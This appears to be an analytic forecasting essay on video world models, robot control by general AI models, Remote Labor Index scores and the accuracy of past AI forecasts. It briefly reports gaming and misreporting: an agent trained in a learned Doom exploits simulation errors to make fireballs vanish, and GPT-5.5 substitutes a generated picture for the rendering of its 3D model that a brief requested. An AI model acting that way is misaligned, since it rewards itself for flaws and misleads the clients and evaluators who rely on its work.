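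A world model has to produce frames in order, because the next frame depends on what the user does, whereas a generator such as Sora works on a whole clip at once. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description of the world, the frames so far and the user's latest input. Most video on the internet has no record of key presses, which makes it hard to learn what actions do. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Genie solves this by learning its own set of actions from raw video. Each action has a consistent effect, so a user can steer with them, though they don't correspond neatly to physical movements.

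A user of Genie 3 types a description, such as a canyon in Iceland, and moves through the world the model generates. The user can type further instructions to change the weather or add a character. If the user walks away from a building and comes back within a minute, the trees beside it should still be the same. The model supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction. It also limits what an agent can do directly, and it has difficulty simulating interactions between several independent agents.

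The limit on scene length is hard to remove because small errors accumulate from frame to frame. Suppose, for illustration, that a scene had a 1% chance each second of going permanently wrong. About 55% of scenes would survive one minute and 30% would survive two, but practically none would survive an hour.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor on 27 October with sound and better physics. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. This presumably compares their memories, since DeepMind had described Genie 3's worlds as largely consistent for several minutes. If the length kept doubling every 15 months, it would reach one hour in about six more years, but one doubling isn't a trend, and DeepMind may have traded length for speed or cost. In February 2026, Claude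 Opus 4.6 could already complete half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, so generated worlds are far too short to train agents for work of that kind.

### Why video might matter

The argument that video leads to superintelligence starts from the claim that a model can't predict video well without learning how objects and people behave. OpenAI titled its 2024 report on Sora *Video generation models as world simulators*, and tests of physical plausibility such as *PhyMetric* (2026) still cite it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit DeepMind's own video generators, Veo 2 and Veo 3, with a deep understanding of intuitive physics.

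The argument then depends on whether that knowledge transfers to planning and robotics. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI's researchers believed at the start of 2026 that it would transfer, and expected to make progress on robots by building on models such as Sora. DeepMind's related idea is that agents could practise in an unlimited supply of generated worlds.

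The boldest claim is that general intelligence requires this kind of learning. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Google's *Project Genie* contrasts agents built for one environment, such as chess, with AGI, which will require systems that can handle the diversity of the real world. Yann LeCun's 2022 claim about pushing a table was stronger than DeepMind's position, which is compatible with a language model reaching AGI alone, but more slowly.

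Finally, commercial demand is supposed to pay for the learning. Runway is the best example, because it sells video tools to studios and has released a world model, GWM Worlds 2. Investors and chip companies are interested too. The Indian Express reports that AMD bought Fei-Fei Li's startup World Labs for $8.2 billion. But creative customers supply only a small share of the industry's money, and Google's world models depend on them much less than Runway's do.

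Superintelligence depends on video only if the claims about learning, transfer and necessity are all true. A forecaster might give the learning claim an 80% chance, the transfer claim 60% if the learning claim is true, and the necessity claim 20% if both are. The probability that superintelligence depends on video is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 10%.

### What Veo 3 could do without special training

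The best evidence that video generators learn something general comes from DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo an image and an instruction, then checked whether the video solved a task the model had not been trained to do. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

One of the measured tasks was to move a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 produced at least one correct video in ten attempts for 78% of mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which DeepMind had announced about half a year earlier. Allowing ten attempts makes these scores higher than the success rate on a single attempt. If every maze were equally hard, Veo 3 would need only a 14% chance of success on each attempt to score 78%, and Veo 2 would need 1.5%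 to score 14%. The average per attempt could be higher, since some mazes are easier than others.

A language model rewrites the user's instruction before it reaches Veo, so the language model may do some of the reasoning. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably explains the solved sudokus. They checked that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the path through the mazes from the image alone. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written in text characters, but worse on 9×9 ones.

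Specialised vision programs still outperform Veo 3 at the tasks they were built for. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with the best of ten attempts, against 0.90 for the leading specialised program. Its improvement over Veo 2 is more impressive than its scores, and is good evidence that one video model could replace many separate vision programs. Mazes are too simple to show much about whether the same training would help an AI plan a research project.

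### Physical laws or familiar cases

Earlier work suggested that video generators mostly copy their training examples. *Understanding World or Predicting Future*, a 2024 survey, describes experiments by Kang and colleagues in which larger models became perfect on cases like those in their training data but failed on unfamiliar cases and new combinations. The survey calls this "case-based" generalisation. A model that had learned a rule should have been able to apply it outside the range of its examples.

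Newer commercial models also do worse on physics than on appearance. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, while Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. However, an AI system did the marking, and physics is hard to mark. GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6% of the test's physics questions correctly, so marking errors could account for some of the gap.

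*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of that problem by measuring the videos. Its 40 tasks include melting ice, magnets and reflected light. In one, an object launched at 45 degrees lands at its starting height, so its peak height should be a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. Software can check that ratio in pixels without knowing the true size of anything in the video.

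The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100 across 1,280 videos. Visual consistency supplies 15% of the score, and a video below a consistency threshold gets no credit for physics, however well its objects move, so the score is not the percentage of physics the model got right. Neither Veo nor Sora was among the eight. Still, these are recent models, including ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, and a reliable simulator of the world should score much higher.

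The strongest opposing evidence is a lamp experiment by Li and colleagues. They adapted six video models to show an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, using 5,206 training videos and no explicit physics, and tested them on 400 cases with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths and objects.

A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer to complete a swing at 60 degrees than at 10, an effect that a simplified, linear pendulum can't reproduce. The effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored it with almost no penalty, but five of the six models reproduced it. All six also reproduced resonance, with the object swinging most when the ceiling shook at the object's natural frequency.

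But most of the models needed to see the motion first. Five of them continued with the right period after two seconds of correct swinging. Only one produced the right period from a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, and in only three of four runs. Another left the lamp hanging in mid-air. A model can apparently learn a law and still fail to apply it where it should, so a low score on a physics test may understate what the model has learned.

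The lamp experiment is weaker evidence that models can learn physics from ordinary video. Before the extra training, none of the six models could produce a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The small pictures on black backgrounds may have contributed to these failures, but the skill came largely from thousands of examples made for the training. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), treats it as an open question whether watching video is enough or a model must also act and see the consequences.

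### Practice inside a generated world

An agent trained in a generated world can learn the wrong lessons from that world's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of the video game *Doom*. The agent got a high score partly by making incoming fireballs disappear, which the real game doesn't allow. Training rewards whatever works in the simulation, so agents tend to find the simulation's errors.

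Better world models contain fewer such mistakes, but a more capable agent is also better at finding them. *WoVR+* (2026), a project that trains robot controllers by reinforcement learning inside a generated world, therefore tests both the world's picture quality and whether it can be used to evaluate controllers reliably. It also extends the experiments to real robots.

DeepMind placed an agent called SIMA in worlds made by Genie 3 and gave it goals. SIMA could carry out longer sequences of actions because the worlds stayed consistent, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter don't report that practice there made it better at anything else. The Free Press Journal reports in *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* that a Gemini model split a robot's task into steps, which Genie 4 simulated, and that Waymo used Genie 3 to build a driving simulator. Driving is a sensible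 use because a car company needs to rehearse rare accidents, and two minutes is long enough to simulate many of them.

In these products, language models help world models more than the reverse. The Indian Express describes Gemini as a director for Genie 4, planning steps and checking frames. If learning from video were the missing ingredient in general intelligence, one would expect the world model to eventually improve Gemini.

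### OpenAI's robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group, and the applied and hardware teams joined the product organisation. OpenAI told Shao that it still intended to build robots. It had changed its approach because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra had turned out to control robots directly.

OpenAI had left robotics once before, in 2020. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that AI made enormous progress wherever data was plentiful, but robotics had too little, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). Generated worlds are supposed to fix that shortage. The shortage also matters less if a general model can control a robot without much robot data.

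OpenAI also had much the same financial reasons to reorganise as to close Sora. But other groups have measured what Astra can do. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated robot benchmark, with 50 attempts at each, and compared it with 40 systems trained to control robots. Astra chose each movement itself, and simple software converted its choices into joint commands. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

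| Controller | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| DM0.5, the best trained system | 19.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| OpenWAM-α | 11.9 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

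OpenWAM-α comes closest to the video approach, because it is a type of model that predicts future images as well as actions. It beats Astra on precision and on long tasks. GalaxeaVLA, a type of model that maps images and instructions to movements, beats both of them on precision and on long tasks. Training on robots seems to explain their advantage over Astra better than predicting video does.

Astra led the trained systems on average, but the comparison wasn't quite even because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained systems didn't get. Astra also still failed more than three-quarters of the time. But GPT-5.5 almost never succeeded with the same interface, so Astra improved on it about 25-fold without any training for the benchmark.

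Astra's results vary a lot with the task. An Nvidia study cited in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) found that an agent using Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated object-handling tasks, against 51% for the best specialised model. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, measured a 76% success rate on another benchmark but only 11.1% on tasks they designed to require careful turning and alignment. On real robots, Astra succeeded 40% of the time. It reliably picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, but it responded slowly and sometimes gripped things unsafely.

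Combining general and specialised models may work better for now. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 48% success on selected RoboDojo tasks when Astra worked with a trained robot controller. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that robots would still need small models on board, because a language model on a distant server needs a constant connection.

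The reorganisation is therefore good evidence that a general AI can begin controlling robots without a separate video generator. It is much weaker evidence about whether visual data is useful. Astra takes camera images as input and may have learned some of its spatial sense from pictures or video in its training, so it isn't a test of learning from text alone.

### A needed step, a shortcut or a side branch

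A dedicated video world model doesn't look necessary for superintelligence at cognitive tasks. Astra scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI. It also learned to play unfamiliar abstract games by writing down their mechanics as logical rules and planning with them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. These rules are also a world model, in the sense that they can be used to predict what an action will do, but Astra didn't have to generate any video frames.

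Rules are harder to write for a real kitchen than for an abstract game, so video could still be a shortcut to physical skill. But the definition of superintelligence used here doesn't include physical skill. An AI could meet it and still knock over a tower of blocks, as Astra did in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The 95% of remote jobs that define Top-Expert-Dominating AI don't require physical skill either. Some cognitive jobs, such as designing a mechanism or editing a film, do depend on visual judgement, and training on video could help with film editing.

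World models could bring forward the arrival of capable robots by much more, perhaps by a year or longer if practice in generated worlds replaced most practice on real machines. That is a guess, because nobody has shown how much real practice generated worlds can replace. Capable robots would speed the arrival of superintelligence mainly by building chip factories and power stations faster. This would matter if superintelligence were otherwise due well after 2030, when those could be the main limits, but hardly at all if it were due in 2028.

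Astra's success with robots is also a small reason to expect superintelligence sooner. The forecaster above gave a 10% chance that superintelligence depends on learning from video. If results like Astra's are three times as likely without that dependence (another invented number), the 10% falls to 3.6%. If waiting for that learning would add three years, the expected date becomes earlier by 6.4% of 36 months, or a little over two months. Anyone who has already shortened their forecast because of Astra's other abilities should make a smaller adjustment.

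A direct comparison could justify a much larger change. A company could train two general models with equal compute, one with a large share of video and one without, and test both on work unrelated to video. If the first were clearly better at choosing research directions or running long projects, training on video would speed progress towards superintelligence, and the size of the advantage would give a rough estimate of how many months it saves. If the two models did equally well, the video would have used compute without improving that work.

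For robots, the result to look for is an agent that practises only in a generated world and then does precise, unfamiliar jobs on real machines about as reliably as a person. It should also beat an agent given the same budget for ordinary simulators and real practice. Generated worlds that stayed consistent for hours would make this result more likely. They could also help train agents for office work, but only if the people, documents and software in them behaved realistically enough for the skills to carry over.

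## The Remote Labor Index and creative work as a test of general ability

Creative uses of AI do little to speed the arrival of superintelligence, but success at creative work can be a sign that it is near. Superintelligence would have to be good at tasks that no program can grade, including much creative work. For example, a program can check whether the measurements on a floor plan add up, but not whether people would want to live in the home.

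The broadest test of such work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025. It tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and measures how often a client would accept the AI's work.

### Where the projects came from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs, and they supplied 550 projects, each with a brief, the input files and the finished work. After several rounds of checks and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, the test had 240 projects.

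The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000, which pulls the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the largest categories include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Music composition makes up about 6%. One brief asks for a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over that the client supplies.

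The test leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which probably raises AI's scores. It also leaves out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects in 2025, and this lowers the scores. So a score of 41% doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work.

### How evaluators judge the work

Three evaluators each judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

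Evaluators know which version is the professional's because they use it as the reference, so a dislike of AI work could lower the scores. A score of 41% is also closer to an ordinary professional's than 41% in an exam would suggest. If two equally good freelancers did every project, the second would do at least as well as the first only a little over half the time, depending on how many ties there were.

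Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time at launch, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. Two of the researchers also rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, which is more reassuring. The team also audited every success, which was easy when there were only a handful.

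### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The July scores below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The number of projects is calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Published by | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
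| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 beat Astra by one project, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be luck, since the margin of error for 99 passes out of 240 is about 6 percentage points either way.

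The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Going from 6 passes to 99 takes about four doublings, which fits the 13 months between the two announcements. But Manus had produced most of its entries in June 2025. Counting from then, the rise took about 17 months, or about four months per doubling.

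The score can't keep doubling for long, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and the next would take it past 100%. It makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of passing (passes divided by failures), which rose from about 0.03 to 0.7. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, the best model will reach a score of 90% between about September and December 2027. This estimate is crude because it relies on only two points, and disputed judgements may keep even an excellent model well below 90%.

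### A stronger setup and an all-or-nothing mark

Some of the rise came from giving the models more time, money and tools. At launch, agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project, and those in Scale AI's computer-use setup normally had an hour. By July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent acted as a critical client, and the first kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run.

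Measuring exactly how much the new conditions helped would require running the old models under them. Opus 4.8, tested under the new conditions, scored twice as high as Opus 4.6 did under the old ones, which gives a rough upper limit. Even if the conditions explain that whole difference, they account for only one of the four doublings. Fable 5.2 scored five times as high as Opus 4.8 with the same limit of 24 hours per project.

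The scoring exaggerates changes in ability, because a project with one serious flaw fails. Suppose a typical project has ten requirements, and a model's meeting one doesn't affect its chance of meeting the others. A model that meets each one 69% of the time passes 2.5% of projects. At 84% it passes about 18%, and at 91.5% it passes 41%. Fable 5.2 could therefore have doubled Fable 5.1's score by getting somewhat better at everything.

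The number of acceptable projects more than quadrupled in eight months, but if a project has ten requirements, ability at each part of the job rose by about a fifth. This is a good reason to doubt the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026), which took the July scores to suggest that the capabilities of leading models had more than quadrupled in that time.

Tests that give partial credit support this reading. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of requirements met on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%, and a computer-use score rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI figures which imply that the older GPT-6 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on a third test, Agents' Last Exam. Yet Fable 5.2 passes twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*,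 thezvi judged that the model wouldn't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for very hard, long or complicated tasks.

Better vision may explain part of the jump, because someone who models a ring or draws a floor plan has to notice when it looks wrong. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% at reading charts, up from 44.8%, and 64.9% at controlling a simulated robot from camera images, up from 27.6%. But GPT-6 Astra reads charts nearly as well as Fable 5.2 and passes half as many projects, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

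### What still goes wrong

The failures at launch were often basic. Mazeika and colleagues examined roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound effects, audio editing, logos, advertisements, reports and data visualisations.

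By July the mistakes were subtler. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that a client would have rejected it. The brief for a bathroom redesign asked GPT-5.5 for a rendering of its 3D model, but it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Its 3D model was untextured and malformed.

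Fable 5.2 still failed 141 projects. These probably weren't just the longest projects, because in July the models' success rates weren't lower on projects that take people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game by playing it. METR's time horizon therefore doesn't fit this kind of work, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder. Cheap projects may be easier, though. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but those made up only 1.2% of the total value.

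Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar gap between completing part of a task and doing it well enough in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

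### Hit songs and bestselling novels

AI researchers forecast creative milestones long before anyone sold AI-generated songs. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and produce it as a complete audio file. The median answer was around 2027 for the song and 2049 for a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. In their 2023 survey, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could make a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician.

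AI-generated songs have already topped some charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached first place on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. This doesn't meet the 2016 survey's condition, because the chart counts only paid downloads in one genre, and a few thousand sales can be enough for first place. The American Top 40 usually means the top 40 places on the Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio and sales across all genres. The condition also requires the system to compose the whole song. Telisha Jones writes the lyrics for the AI singer Xania Monet, so a hit for Monet would only partly count.

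A song can be "good enough to reach" the Top 40 without getting there. An excellent song with no promotion could meet the condition, and a mediocre one that sold as a novelty would not. The 2023 wording is easier to test. Deezer's finding that 97% of people couldn't recognise generated songs suggests that AI is close, although imitating a particular musician is a different task.

Either song would be weak evidence of superintelligence, since a specialised generator could make it. A novel requires a model to keep the plot and characters coherent over 100,000 words. It would be better evidence if a general-purpose model wrote a novel that became a bestseller on its merits in 2027, more than twenty years before the median forecast from 2016.

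### Blind comparisons

Blind tests keep any prejudice against AI from affecting readers' judgments. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets alongside imitations by GPT-3.5. The participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They were not poetry experts, and they tended to prefer the AI's poems, perhaps because those were easier to understand.

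In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had 159 readers, some of them experts with graduate training in creative writing, compare short passages by professional writers and by AI imitating famous authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, though only modestly for overall quality. That result is impressive for imitations of a few hundred words, but it is weaker evidence of whether AI can decide what is worth writing.

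OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching professionals when experts blindly compared human and AI work from 44 occupations. That month, no AI passed more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval used well-defined tasks with all the context supplied, and much of the output was documents, slides and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, often in formats that models found hard even to open. AI could therefore write a good report well before it could deliver a finished animation. By November 2026 it was delivering some finished animations too, so the rise in Remote Labor Index scores is evidence that progress has spread beyond well-defined office tasks.

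### From checkable answers to taste

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can mark a million answers to a maths problem, but scoring a million logos requires either many human judges or another AI that predicts how people would rate them.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge of this kind for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models so that it passed about 3% of their work, as people did. It then passed far too many projects by two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, against 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.3%. People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that it accepted. A developer who used this judge for training would often reward work that people would reject. For example, a judge that doesn't open the 3D model would reward a faked rendering like GPT-5.5's bathroom.

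Still, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the critic agent improved their work, so a flawed judge can be useful. Programs can also check much of a creative project, such as whether an animation lasts 60 seconds, whether the files open, and whether the rooms match the supplied measurements. A model that has learned from coding to test its work before submitting it should do better on these requirements. That doesn't mean it can tell which of two good logos is better, and Chakrabarty's experts changed their minds only after the model had been trained on particular authors' work.

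Work that is easy to check isn't always easy for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives a figure of 69% for communication tasks. People may accept a mediocre message more readily than mediocre code, but AI's success doesn't seem to depend only on whether a computer can check the work.

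### How much the rise should change a forecast

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% has two broad explanations. Models may be getting much better at open-ended work in general, including the judgement it takes. Or they may mostly have got better at using software, handling files and viewing their own output, helped by larger budgets. Both are surely true to some extent, but it is unclear which contributed more.

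The failures at launch make the second explanation plausible. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, and better file handling would not have rescued those projects. It might in principle have rescued many of the other 54%, which is a larger share than the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 passes. In practice it would have rescued fewer, because a truncated video might have looked bad even if it had been complete.

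Suppose that before seeing the scores, a forecaster gave a 40% chance that open-ended judgement was improving quickly. A rise this large seems 30% likely if judgement was improving quickly and 15% likely if the gains came mainly from tools. The likelihood ratio is 2, so by Bayes's rule the forecaster's estimate rises from 40% to 57%.

Fast progress in judgement wouldn't guarantee that superintelligence arrives early. Suppose the forecaster gives superintelligence before 2030 a 40% chance if judgement is improving quickly and a 15% chance if it isn't. The overall forecast was then 25% before the rise (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15%) and is 29% after it. Certainty that judgement was improving quickly would raise it only to 40%.

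Most forecasters should change their forecasts by less than that, because they already knew much about Fable 5.2 and its predecessors. METR had reported Anthropic's doubled pace four days before Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the model had solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Forecasters who expected such a model to be good at creative projects should be less surprised by its score.

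Some of AI's success in creative work comes from its skill at coding. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking the model for something impressive and getting a short film with a twist ending, made entirely in code. He thought it was as good as a human expert could make that way. The twist is a matter of taste, but the film also relied on coding, which developers can train with automatic checks. The same is probably true of the model's 3D models and animations. A forecaster who has already counted progress in coding shouldn't count all of this as further progress.

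If the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 for these reasons, the forecast rises from 25% to 27.5%. At one percentage point per month, that moves the forecast two or three months earlier. The probabilities are invented, so the shift could easily be one month or five.

The index adds something that coding and mathematics scores can't, because people mark the work. This addresses Naam's objection that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them. To separate the effect of better judgement from that of better tools, the Center for AI Safety could run Manus or Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the 2026 budgets, software and critic. The setup would explain very little of the rise if these older models still passed only 3% or 4% of projects, but more than half of the four doublings if they passed 15%. Evaluators could also mark taste separately from completeness, using only projects in which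 every file opened and every requested part was present. A steep rise on that measure would justify a likelihood ratio well above 2.

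## Forecasts made in 2025 compared with what happened

A forecaster who moves a date by two or three months because of a test score is relying on judgement, which can be consistently wrong in one direction. If forecasters usually react too little to AI news, shifts of that size are too small. Events have now settled or overtaken many forecasts made in 2025, so it is possible to check whether forecasters reacted too little.

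### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and he himself had expected. Nearly all of them had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main exception, and were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

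| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
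| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The largest miss is in the last row. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months later. Todd had expected a wide gap between AI answering hard questions with known answers and AI having new ideas.

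He gives two reasons for his other misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step, but on the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

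Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the intervals he gave, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. How bad that record is depends on the confidence level of the intervals. With well-calibrated 90% intervals, two or more misses out of five would happen only about 8% of the time, but with 50% intervals, two or three misses would be expected.

### How the questions tilt the result

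Most of Todd's questions concern mathematics, programming and revenue, areas that all advanced very quickly. The same training on checkable problems improved both mathematics and programming. A forecaster who underestimated that method would be wrong on all the mathematics and programming rows, so the table contains fewer independent mistakes than rows. Forecasters did better on questions about the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

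Forecasters look much better in a different survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions 421 people made about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were recruited through social media and an AI newsletter.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
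| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters got FrontierMath almost exactly right, although Todd, writing in August 2025, expected a lower score a full year later. They were an unusual group, in that half expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Even so, their revenue forecast was off by nearly half. Epoch finds that a more up-to-date starting figure would have fixed only part of the error, since revenue grew 4.8x in the year.

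Accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence that a forecaster's date for superintelligence is right. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive, if one of them thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress towards it.

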